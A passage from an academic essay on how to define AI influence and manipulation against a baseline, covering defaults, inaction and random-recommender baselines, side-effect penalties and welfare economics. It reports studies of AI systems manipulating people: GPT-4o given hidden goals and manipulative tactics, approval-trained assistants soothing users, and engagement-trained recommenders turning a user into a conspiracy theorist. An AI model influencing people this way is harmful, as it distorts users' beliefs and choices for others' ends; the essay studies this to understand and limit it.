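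For simple arrangements, a company can put itself in Carolyn's position by running experiments. The bank that tested both defaults on its customers knows how each one affects their choices. If it can only use screens with one of those defaults, it is like the warden with two colours of paint. If it could also show a screen with nothing selected, but has never tested one, it is like Bridget.

On this view, if the bank tests only the more profitable screen and uses it, customers can complain that it chose to steer them. Oddly, that complaint disappears if the bank goes on to test all the alternatives and keeps the same screen, although nothing has changed for the customers. Ivanković and Moles can reply that customers may still object to being steered towards the bank's profit instead of their own interests. That is true, but it means their argument protects a well-informed company from only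 one kind of complaint.

A chatbot has too many possible replies for its developer to test each one on people, so the developer would need a way to predict their effects. One option is to use language models. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied how well these models can predict such effects. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4o over five to ten exchanges, and then rated the statement again. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

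The researchers then had language models predict how much each person's belief had shifted. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was about 0.3 to 0.5, which means the predictions accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models also tended to overestimate the shifts, and others to underestimate them.

The models in the study could not predict very accurately how far a given person would move, but Carolyn only needs to know which arrangement will move her customers more on average. A model could predict individuals poorly and still rank two replies correctly, and a consistent overestimate would not change the ranking. A more relevant test would have models rank several replies to the same question, then check the ranking by showing each reply to a different group of people. Newer models may also predict better.

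Shen and colleagues also tested four existing methods for automatically detecting manipulation or persuasion, and found that their scores did not track the size of the belief shifts. Akbulut and colleagues' counts of manipulative tactics also did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds. A developer may have good reasons to screen replies for such tactics, but screening does not show it how its replies affect users' beliefs, in the way that Carolyn knows how the arrangement of food affects students' choices.

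Even if a model can predict the effects of its words, it may not use that ability when it writes a reply, and its developer may never see the predictions. Carolyn knows the effects and picks the layout. In an AI company, the knowledge may be in the model, while the staff who decide how to train it lack that knowledge. For most replies, then, the developer looks more like Bill, except that Bill knows what his one layout does.

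### Aims that come from training

Carolyn, Bill and James could each explain why they chose their layouts. It is less clear what "aim" means for a system whose behaviour comes from training on engagement or approval. In training on approval, people rate a model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. If users prefer replies that soothe their worries, the model will learn to soothe them, even if nobody at the company wanted this. The assistant that left Alice content with her bad diet is an example.

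One option is to count influence as steering only if the developer intends it. A company that trains its model for approval may not care which savings plan users take, so its aim is neutral even if the model moves many of them to plan A. This test gives companies an easy defence, because a company can remain neutral by never finding out what its model does. The EU AI Act does not allow that defence, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to.

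Another option is to ask why training favoured the behaviour. Suppose that replies recommending plan A earn higher ratings than replies comparing both plans. Users may simply like confident answers, with more of them choosing A as a side effect. Training would then have favoured the same replies even if they had changed nobody's choice. Alternatively, users whom the model has persuaded to choose A may feel more satisfied and so give higher ratings. Training would then have favoured the replies because of their effect on choice, which is much closer to steering, although nobody intended it. The two officials differ in a similar way, since one of them would change the list if its effect changed.

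Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model on ratings from people who read the same replies but have no savings plan to choose. If the copy still recommends A, the raters' liking for confident answers is probably enough to explain the recommendation. If it goes back to comparing the plans, that suggests the original model's influence on choices helped raise its ratings.

The link is more direct when a system is trained on engagement, because training rewards the user's choice to keep watching. A video feed trained on viewing time can be neutral in aim between football and cookery while steering people away from closing the app. Anyone who calls such a system neutral should therefore specify which options it is neutral between.

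The philosopher Klenk's definition of manipulation may suit such systems better. He argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Training on approval favours replies because people like them, and these do not always give people good reasons. On Klenk's account, critics could fault the developer for omissions, such as failing to reward replies that help users see the relevant considerations. They would not have to find anyone who wanted users to choose A.

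To find out what training selected for, researchers have to compare the replies it made common with others the model could have given. This is less demanding than establishing what people would have chosen without being influenced. Researchers could find that the model recommends A because doing so persuades people, without knowing how many customers would have chosen A without being influenced. They would still need that number to say how many customers the model had persuaded.

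## Doing nothing, or choosing at random, as the baseline

Formal work on AI influence has mostly used a baseline system that either does nothing or chooses at random. Neither kind of system selects its actions to change what people do, so each seems like a plausible stand-in for no influence.

### Influence as a departure from inaction

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that describes Alice's diet models a person's wants as a reward function, which scores each action the AI system might take. This function can change from one step to the next, and the system's actions can change it. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Over ten steps, a person has a sequence of ten reward functions. Because people are not fully predictable, a policy makes some sequences more likely than others rather than fixing one.

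The probabilities under the inaction policy are what the paper calls the natural evolution of the person's wants. Write s for a sequence of reward functions. A policy π then influences the person if, for at least one s,

P(s | π) ≠ P(s | inaction)

This definition is about what people want, so it can miss influence on what they do. For example, a lost parking form changes what a professor pays but not what she wants. A researcher could cover such cases by comparing the probabilities of people's choices in the same way.

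In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions differently depending on his state:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

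Bob starts in his natural state and would stay there under the inaction policy. A system that opens with conspiracy content therefore influences him.

Whether a system has an incentive to do this depends on its training. Suppose its developers train it to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy content earns −100, because he hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, and then 100, for a total of 0. Doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the content earns 100 in total and doing nothing earns 30. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

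The inaction baseline also gives a sensible result if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. He would return to his natural state if the system left him alone, so a system that keeps showing him conspiracy content influences him by keeping him as he is. This influence would not show up if the baseline were his current wants.

None of this settles whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Diana doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would be glad to see Diana exercise, but the two cases are identical in the model.

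### Why only inaction may pass

Some AI systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are useful largely because they influence people. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a test that allows some influence. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as highly as the inaction policy under every reward function the person could come to have. They say this generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. A system cannot pass just by changing someone's mind, because the person's original wants still count.

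For Bob, only inaction passes. Suppose the system runs for H steps and shows conspiracy content on k of them. Natural Bob's total score is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

He gives inaction 10H, so he prefers it whenever k is more than zero. Influenced Bob gives inaction −100H and would prefer any other policy. But his objection has no effect, because the test compares each policy with inaction, and inaction always ties with itself.

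The choice of baseline therefore decides the result. If the test compared policies with a feed that always showed conspiracy content, influenced Bob would have the veto and only that feed would pass. The mathematics doesn't favour either baseline, but there is a practical reason to choose inaction. Developers can usually decide not to release a system, so it seems fair to ask whether people are better off with it than without it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no active policy passes, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system.

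That would be a serious loss in Diana's case, because her trainer's harmless nudge to exercise fails the test for the same reason as Bob's feed. Under the test, the system should do nothing in four of the paper's five worked examples. In the fifth, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one unit short of his target. The system can raise his target to three by making him more anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks the two units he wanted. This passes the test even though it works by frightening him, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

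### What counts as doing nothing?

All of these definitions assume that the system has some action that amounts to doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this action is hard to identify in practice. They think the assumption is still helpful for theory, and that developers should be more cautious about influence where doing nothing is especially hard to define.

The assumption is reasonable for a system that can stay silent. Diana's trainer can send a message or not, and a researcher could compare what she does in each case. But if the trainer has sent Diana a message every day for a year, she may take a day without one as a sign that she has done enough exercise.

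It is much less clear what doing nothing would mean for a feed. A video app has to show something when a person opens it, and a blank screen would look like a fault. Cafeterias have the same problem. James left the layout he inherited unchanged, but his customers still found the food arranged in a particular way.

One of the paper's examples is a feed that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Neither action is doing nothing, so Carroll and colleagues use news as the baseline, reasoning that a site that ranks by upvotes, such as Reddit, would probably show it by default. They call this choice "somewhat arbitrary", but it determines which feed counts as influencing users. With news as the baseline, a clickbait feed influences users by disillusioning them. If the baseline were clickbait instead, showing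 news would count as influence because it preserves users' trust.

Research on social media has also used other baselines, including posts in chronological order and no platform at all. Having no platform is closest to what Carroll and colleagues seem to mean when they describe inaction as the system "not existing". But a platform that doesn't exist differs from one that exists and does nothing. Without the app, a user might read a newspaper, go to bed earlier or open a rival app with its own ranked feed. The baseline then depends on what else is available, so a competitor's launch could change it even if the original app stays the same.

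Doing nothing is even harder to use as a baseline when an assistant has been asked a question. If a patient asks about an operation, silence would baffle her, and a refusal to answer is itself a reply that could alarm her. Researchers could instead imagine that the assistant did not exist, which may well give a definite answer, but to a different question.

In an invented example, none of 100 patients would have an operation without the assistant, because they would never hear of it. If the assistant says that 90 in 100 patients survive, 60 have the operation. If it says that 10 in 100 die, 45 do. Compared with no assistant, the first reply influences 60 patients and the second 45. But much of this effect comes from learning that the operation exists, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. The difference in wording accounts for 15 patients, but, as with the bank's two defaults, the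 comparison with no assistant does not show how much each wording contributed.

### The random recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to know how a user's preferences would change "naturally", without interference from a recommender. Ideally, they would have observed users who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody can do that, so Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender as an approximation. It still shows people only a small part of what is available, but it doesn't select that part to get a reaction.

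They treated the changes users undergo with a random recommender as "safe", without claiming that these changes are good. By "safe" they meant that a recommender whose users change in roughly the same way is unlikely to be doing anything terrible. Large departures call for investigation. They used users' initial preferences as a second, cruder baseline.

The test used a simulated platform and simulated users, because researchers cannot observe real people's preferences directly. Each preference and each item of content was a direction on a circle, and users got more out of items that pointed the same way as their preferences. Most users started with similar preferences, while the content was spread evenly around the circle. At each step, the recommender offered a selection, the user chose an item, and the user's preferences then moved a little towards ones that seemed easier to satisfy. Users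 chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, which made higher engagement possible there.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximise long-run engagement and another to maximise engagement only at the current step. They trained two more with a penalty for moving users away from the baselines. They scored how well the items users chose matched three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time (this score is engagement), their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, and the small discrepancies in the sums are presumably due to rounding.

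| Recommender | Engagement | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Current step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement and the worst scores on both baselines. Both scores were negative, meaning that the items users ended up choosing would, on balance, have put off the people they were at the start, and would have put off even more strongly the people they would have become with a random feed. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree.

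The improvement in the sum mainly confirms that the training worked, because the penalised recommenders were trained on that sum, with its three parts weighted equally. The comparison between the two recommenders without a penalty is more informative, because neither was trained on the baselines. The long-run system did worse on both baselines, and all four recommenders ranked in the same order on each. If one system moves people further than another when measured against several reasonable baselines, it may not be necessary to decide which baseline is right. The evidence here is limited, because the researchers chose only two baselines and tested them on a single simulated population.

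A real platform would not know its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the training with a model of users built only from records of what users saw and chose. The sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the method still worked. But the records were unusually helpful because in half of them, the recommender had shown the random recommender's selection 80% of the time. Most platforms have spent years selecting content for engagement, and their records would probably contain much less information about how people respond to a random feed.

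### Is the random recommender neutral?

In the simulation, users' preferences also moved under the random recommender. They stayed more spread out than under the systems trained on engagement, but they drifted towards one of the two regions where users are more predictable. The systems trained on engagement pushed users towards the other region.

This does not prove that the random feed caused the drift, because the simulated users might have drifted without it. The simulation cannot show whether they would have, since every user has to choose something from the feed at every step. To find out, the researchers would have needed another baseline, in which users had no feed.

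The two papers can therefore classify the same system differently. If a random feed changes how people's wants develop, the 2022 method treats the change as natural, while the 2024 definition counts it as influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point in the later paper with the example of a policy trained only to be as random as possible, which may change people even though its training doesn't reward doing so.

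A random feed also depends on what it draws from. The random recommender in the simulation showed content in the same proportions as the catalogue, which happened to be perfectly balanced. Suppose instead that a platform has 900 football videos from ten channels and 100 cookery videos from ten others. If it picks videos at random, 90% of the feed is football. If it picks a channel at random and then one of that channel's videos, half of it is football. Both methods are random, so someone has to choose which one to use.

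The catalogue may not be neutral either. If people make football videos because the old recommender promoted them, a random selection from the catalogue will still promote football after the platform switches off the recommender.

### Randomising to avoid control

Besides using randomness for measurement, a choice architect could randomise the arrangement itself so that nobody can accuse her of steering. Wilkinson argues in his 2013 article on nudging that when a layout is random, no person is "under anyone else's control" (quoted by Ivanković and Moles).

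A lottery is also easier to verify than a neutral aim. If an official draws the names on a ballot from a hat in front of the candidates, they don't have to trust her motives.

Critics reply that many arrangements can't sensibly be randomised. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz ask whether a practical director would scatter salad bar ingredients through the line at random, or separate the hamburgers from the buns. Ivanković and Moles find it hard to imagine a random park, or a doctor who randomises how she describes a treatment. They think Grill is right, in many cases, to call randomising "silly".

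The doctor's case is not quite as hopeless as they suggest, because she could toss a coin to decide whether to mention the survival rate or the death rate first. But she can't randomise anything else, including which two descriptions the coin decides between. A chatbot is in much the same position. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get differently worded answers. But training determines how likely each wording is, and a model trained to recommend plan A will recommend it in many different wordings. Giving every possible string of words an equal chance would remove that bias but produce gibberish.

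Ivanković and Moles also point out that choosing a layout truly at random means the manager gives up any veto over the result. A random cafeteria layout might put the iron-supplemented food in the most prominent spot, where it could seriously harm customers with hemochromatosis. The manager will surely want to exclude such layouts. But once she excludes layouts because of their effects, they ask why she should keep the ones that do no good, and at that point she is designing the cafeteria again.

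This is a good objection to the claim that randomising removes the choice architect altogether, but a less convincing reason not to randomise. A manager who rules out one dangerous layout in ten and picks at random from the other nine has much less control over what people eat than one who chooses her favourite. Ivanković and Moles concede that eliminating the choice architect is conceivable in some cases, though they think it would usually be a bad idea.

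### A lottery between two savings plans

The bank's savings plans are an easy case for randomising, because there are only two plans and neither is dangerous. In the earlier example, 80% of customers take A when it is pre-selected and 35% take it when B is. If the bank tosses a coin for each customer, the expected share for A is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 35% = 57.5%

This treats the plans evenly, in that it pre-selects each plan for half the customers. But 57.5% is only the midpoint between the two results, and the coin would produce it whatever customers wanted.

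The bank also had to choose the odds. If it pre-selects A with probability p, the share taking A is 35 + 45p per cent, so it can get any share from 35% to 80% by changing p. Equal odds seem fairest when there is no reason to favour either plan, but it would be strange to insist on equal odds if A had much lower fees. A bank that knows the 35% and 80% figures can predict the lottery's average result, even if it can't tell which customers will get which screen.

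Assume that nobody takes a plan only when the other one is pre-selected. Then 35 customers in 100 take A either way, 20 take B either way, and the remaining 45 take whatever is ticked. The coin makes no difference to the first two groups, but it decides which plan the other 45 get. Nobody at the bank has chosen for those customers, and they haven't really chosen for themselves.

Now suppose that, after careful thought, 40 of these 45 customers would want A and 5 would want B. The lottery gives half of each group the wrong plan, so on average 22.5 customers in 100 end up with one they wouldn't have wanted. Pre-selecting A for everyone would have left only 5 with the wrong plan. The lottery's average would be 22.5 however the 45 were divided, because each of them has an even chance of getting the wrong plan. The bank can do better than the lottery only if it has some way of finding out which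 plan customers would want.

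## Comparing with the least influential option available

Even if every arrangement influences people's choices, researchers could use the least influential one available to the choice architect as a baseline. On this proposal, a system influences people to the extent that their choices differ from those they would have made under that arrangement. Audiologists do something similar when they test hearing in a very quiet booth, which gives useful results even though no room is perfectly silent.

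The proposal accepts that every arrangement has some influence, and relies only on some having more than others. Its baseline, the least influential option available, is something people could see on a screen, unlike a feed that does nothing. The proposal also fits how customers complain. A customer who finds plan A already ticked is likely to say that the bank should have left both boxes empty, without claiming that an empty form has no influence.

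This version of the proposal is a reconstruction. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and AI researchers came up with parts of it, mostly for purposes other than defining manipulation.

### Degrees of neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher, Appel and colleagues quote him in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) to support their view that AI developers should try to approximate political neutrality even though they cannot achieve it. The paper describes eight ways to do this, from refusing to answer to presenting every reasonable point of view.

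However, Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads the same book as arguing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. For Raz, being neutral means helping or hindering each side equally. His example is Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied goods that only one of them lacked. If withholding the goods counts as hindering that country, Uruguay is not neutral until it starts sending them. But on the ordinary view, starting to send them after the war had begun would have broken its neutrality.

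Iwasa also quotes Raz's statement of the argument that neutrality depends on a baseline, and that there are always rival baselines with "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others". If that is right, degrees of neutrality also depend on a baseline, since being close to neutral means being close to some neutral point.

Whether one option is closer to neutral than another also depends on how closeness is measured. In an example of Iwasa's, three citizens want the state to supply some good at levels of −4, 1 and 6. If the state supplies 1, one citizen gets exactly what he wants and the other two are each 5 away. If it supplies 1,000, the citizens are 1,004, 999 and 994 away. Iwasa counts supplying 1,000 as closer to neutral, though nobody wants it. The three distances are nearly equal in proportion, but the difference between the best-served and worst-served citizens grows from 5 to 10,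 so by that measure the state becomes less neutral.

### Least restriction and low impact

In many legal systems, a government that limits a right must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. *Nudging and the Safeguards of the Rule of Law* cites a chapter by Mark Schweizer on whether this principle could oblige governments to nudge. The question makes sense because a nudge, unlike a ban, leaves every option open. But restriction is different from influence. The bank restricts nobody by pre-selecting plan A, yet its choice of default can change which plan 45 in 100 customers end up with.

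Research on AI side effects comes closer to the proposal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an AI agent that crosses a room to avoid breaking a vase on the way, without anyone having to give it a rule about vases. At each step, they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

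The number β determines how much the penalty counts. A developer also has to choose a baseline state and a way to measure deviation from it, and either choice can cause trouble. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, some versions of the penalty led an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have been irreversible. When they instead used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt sometimes put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. One measure of deviation gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

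Krakovna and colleagues preferred a baseline of the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. This avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem, but they acknowledge a flaw. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash, so the penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a baseline like that is hard to define for every task.

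This research can't establish which arrangement has the least influence, because a developer has to choose a baseline before measuring impact. The measures are also hard to use outside simple simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that they require the environment's state to be observable, which is unrealistic for advanced agents in open-ended settings. People's preferences are presumably harder to observe than physical objects. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting how far an AI system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, rather than guaranteeing neutrality. A developer enforcing such a limit would also have to choose a baseline for measuring the shift.

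### Active choice as a candidate

Active choice, which requires people to pick an option, is an obvious candidate for the least influential option. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), by the economists Carroll, Choi and colleagues, studied a US financial company that had used it unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. The company then switched to a telephone system, under which employees stayed out unless they called to join. It made the change for administrative convenience and did not expect it to affect their decisions.

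Three months after starting, 69% of the employees who had to return the form had enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. This suggests that the telephone system mainly delayed enrollment rather than preventing it. If so, the 69% rate was closer to what employees wanted than the 41% rate.

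The company still had a default. It treated a missing form as a decision not to enrol, though it did not publicise this. Only 5% of employees failed to return the form, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms and because the human resources department sent reminders.

Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, points out that choice architects always have to decide what happens to people who refuse to choose. He still thinks active choice differs from a default. But a company that demands an answer overrides the wishes of people who would rather not choose, perhaps because they are busy, find the question confusing or fear making a mistake. As a compromise, he suggests asking people whether they want to choose or rely on a default. An active-choice form may therefore strongly influence whether people deal with the question at all, while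 having little influence on which option they take.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy has proposed a similar baseline, comparing an AI agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. But if the bank's assistant hands the decision to the customer, it still has to name one plan first and describe both.

### Least influential by what measure?

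Engineers can measure how quiet a booth is without testing anyone's hearing, but no similar instrument measures how much an arrangement influences people's choices. The natural way to measure that influence is to compare the arrangement's result with the uninfluenced result, which the bank does not know.

Suppose the bank tests a third screen, with neither plan selected and A listed first, and 60% of customers take A. The other two results, also invented, were 80% with A pre-selected and 35% with B pre-selected. The least influential screen is the one whose result is closest to x, the percentage who would take A uninfluenced. That is the screen with A pre-selected if x is above 70, the one with no default if x is between 47.5 and 70, and the one with B pre-selected if x is below 47.5. The bank therefore needs to know roughly where x lies before it can say which screen is the least influential.

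If the bank assumes that the screen with no default is best, its estimates of influence can be badly wrong. Suppose x is really 50. Measured from the screen with no default, pre-selecting A appears to move 20 customers in 100 and pre-selecting B appears to move 25. The true figures are 30 and 15, so the bank would wrongly conclude that pre-selecting B has more influence than pre-selecting A.

### The largest gap between arrangements

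The bank can avoid x by comparing the screens only with one another. For each screen, it finds the largest gap between that screen's result and any other screen's result. The screen whose largest gap is smallest counts as the least influential. The table shows these gaps for the three screens, and again after the bank adds a fourth, which has no default but carries a scare message that leaves only 5% of customers taking A.

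| Screen | Share taking A | Largest gap, three screens | Largest gap, four screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pre-selected | 80% | 45 | 75 |
| B pre-selected | 35% | 45 | 45 |
| No default, A listed first | 60% | 25 | 55 |
| No default, scare message against A | 5% | – | 75 |

Of the three screens, the one with no default and no scare message is clearly the least influential. This result matters because, if x lies between the lowest and highest results, a screen's largest gap is also the biggest error the bank could make by treating that screen's result as uninfluenced. The 60% figure could be wrong by at most 25 points, and the other two by as much as 45.

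Once the bank adds the scare message, pre-selecting B wins instead, even though the customers and the original three screens haven't changed. The winner is always the screen whose result is closest to the midpoint between the two most extreme results, and the scare message moves that midpoint from 57.5 to 42.5.

A bank that earns more from plan B could make pre-selecting B count as no influence at all just by designing the scare message and testing it on a few customers. A bank that prefers A could say that its software cannot pre-select B, and design a screen that hides B in a submenu, so that 98% take A. The results would then be 60%, 80% and 98%, and pre-selecting A would have the smallest largest gap, at 20 points.

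Using the average gap instead of the largest reduces the effect of a single extreme screen, but does not solve the problem. With three screens, the one with no default still has the smallest average gap, at 22.5 points. With four, it ties with pre-selecting B at 33.3. The bank can then break the tie in favour of pre-selecting B by adding a second, slightly reworded scare message that also leaves 5% taking A.

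A better reply is that the scare message should never have been on the list, because nobody thinks the 5% reflects what customers want. This is sensible but relies on a judgement about x. Regulators could instead exclude screens that lie to customers or frighten them, since they can often recognise such screens without a baseline. They would still have to decide which of the remaining orders, wordings and defaults count as available, and the result can depend on that list.

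### Effort and the number of people swayed

The bank could also compare how much effort each option takes. When A is pre-selected, customers who want B have to make an extra tap, whereas either plan takes a single tap when neither is selected. The bank can count taps without knowing x, and designing another screen doesn't change the count for the first.

Effort is a poor guide to influence. Employees in automatic retirement plans can easily change their contribution rate and investments, yet Carroll, Choi and colleagues report that about three quarters of participants initially keep both defaults. Counting taps also ignores wording. The scare message takes no taps to read, so its screen would tie with the other screen that has no default, even though 5% of customers take A on one and 60% on the other.

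The bank cannot work out from the percentages how many people an arrangement sways, though that count seems a more direct measure. Suppose it rewrites the screen with no default to emphasise A's higher returns and higher fees. The returns win over 20 customers in 100 and the fees put off another 20. The share taking A is still 60%, although 40 customers have changed their choice. If the bank shows each version to a different group and gets 60% both times, anywhere from 0 to 80 customers in 100 might choose differently under the other version. Showing both versions to the same customers might not help, because their first choice could affect their second.

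Counting changed choices also misses smaller effects. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends recording the direction and size of each change in belief, including when an AI system strengthens or weakens a view without reversing it. A customer who was certain about A and now barely prefers it has been influenced, even if she still chooses A.

Even a perfect record of everyone's choices would not show which screen influences customers least, because a screen can only sway customers compared with another screen. Some customers would pick the same plan on every screen, so no screen sways them. But the number of such customers describes the whole set of screens and does not show which one least influences everyone else.

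### When the least influential option is a bad one

Even if people agree on how to measure influence, the least influential arrangement might be one that nobody should use. A chatbot that refuses to answer a political question will probably influence the user's views less than one that answers. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but they do not rate it as useful or as respecting the user's control over the information she gets. They add that refusal can do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority group from learning their rights.

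Strong influence can also do a lot of good. Many poor children in the US missed out on free school lunches because the application was too difficult. School districts then began enrolling them by default. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, this added as many as 250,000 poor children to the programme.

Sunstein (2014) argues in *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* that people required to make an active choice in a complex and unfamiliar area may make mistakes that seriously hurt them, which is a strong argument for a default. Carroll, Choi and colleagues' economic model favours active choice when people tend to procrastinate and need very different savings rates, but financial illiteracy favours automatic enrolment. They think a clear default is probably best for choosing investments.

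Keeping one's influence small can also favour whoever is already stronger. Iwasa repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to back them in a dispute, and if he stays out or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. The younger child then has good reason to think the father unfair, even though he may be neutral.

The best reply to these cases is that a baseline can serve as a reference point for measurement, as sea level does for the height of mountains, without being a recommendation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes a similar distinction, noting that research on side effects uses its baselines to measure impact, not to judge performance. Krakovna and colleagues also let an agent depart from the baseline when the reward outweighs the penalty, so it may break eggs if its task is to make an omelette. Similarly, a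 school district can admit that automatic enrolment has a strong influence and defend it by pointing to the children who now get lunch.

Defenders could also borrow from the law and compare only arrangements that achieve the choice architect's purpose. This would rule out useless refusals, but the result would depend on how someone describes the purpose. A screen with no default will do if the bank wants to help customers compare plans, but only pre-selecting A may qualify if it wants to sell as much of A as possible.

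### Weak but illegitimate influence

An influence can be small and still be wrong. Suppose the bank's assistant lies about plan B and the lie moves 1 customer in 100 to plan A, while an accurate table of fees moves 30 in 100. The table has much more influence, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. Small effects also add up. At a bank with ten million customers, the lie would move 100,000 people.

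Defenders can reply that the size of an influence was never meant to determine whether it is legitimate, and that a separate test of the method of influence, such as Susser's, can determine that. This reply seems right, but it means that comparing with the least influential option only helps measure how much difference the influence made.

### What the bank would have to explain

The proposal is more useful for ranking arrangements, because a ranking may need only a rough estimate of x. If at least 20% of customers would take A uninfluenced, pre-selecting B moves the total less than the scare message does. If x is below 70, the screen with no default moves it less than pre-selecting A. The bank might be able to support such limits with surveys or evidence from similar products, even though it could not say whether x is 50 or 65.

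Such a ranking can also shift the burden of justification. On the legal site Verfassungsblog, Sunstein accepts that a government that sets a default must explain itself, even though people can still choose something else. A regulator could ask the same of a firm that uses a more influential arrangement than it needs to. The bank would then have to say why it pre-selects A when it could leave both boxes empty. It might answer that A has much lower fees and that customers often abandon the form when nothing is selected. If its only reason is that it earns more from A, the customer who complained has a stronger case.

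But the bank still could not say how many customers it had influenced. Pre-selecting A adds 20 customers in 100 compared with the screen that has no default, but that screen lists A first, which may already have led some customers to choose A. Listing B first might produce a different figure, and the bank would again have to decide which screen to use as the baseline.

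## Working out what people want without a neutral arrangement

The bank would not have to choose a baseline screen if it could find out which savings plan its customers prefer. Then x would be the percentage of customers who prefer plan A, and a default would influence customers to the extent that it led them to take the plan they do not prefer. The bank infers preferences by comparing choices made on several screens, none of which has to be neutral. The method comes from behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices depend on details such as the default.

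### Choices that hold under every arrangement

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. A bank can therefore say that plan A is better for a customer if she chooses it on every version of the screen. If she instead takes whichever plan the bank has pre-selected, her choices conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel leave open which plan is better for her.

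Bernheim and Rangel assume fairly little about people. They assume that people choose something in every situation, and that the analyst knows what they would choose from any finite set of options, either from observation or from a reliable model. The analyst must also separate features of the options from conditions of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's color would, so it is a feature of the option, but the pre-selection of a plan matters only to the person filling in the form, so it is a condition of choosing.

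On these assumptions, they prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, so every finite set has at least one option that no other option beats. But the ranking can leave a lot undecided, and adding arrangements can create conflicts but cannot remove them. Assume again that 35 customers in 100 take A on both default screens, 20 take B on both, and 45 follow the default. If the bank adds the screen with the scare message, on which only 5 in 100 take A, at least 30 of the 35 no longer choose A every time. As with the least influential option, the result depends on which screens the bank includes.

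Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to the UK sometimes look the wrong way and step into traffic, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Without knowing x, the bank could test what customers believe about the fees after reading the scare message, and exclude that screen if their beliefs are false. But an accurate message would pass this test even if it was alarming. Bernheim and Rangel also mention excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate" people, but a definition of manipulation can't rely on that exclusion, because the analyst would have to identify manipulative screens before having a baseline.

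### Inferring preferences from people who resist the default

This ranking requires knowing what each person chooses under every arrangement, but a bank usually sees a customer choose only once. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows what researchers can learn when they see each person choose under only one arrangement.

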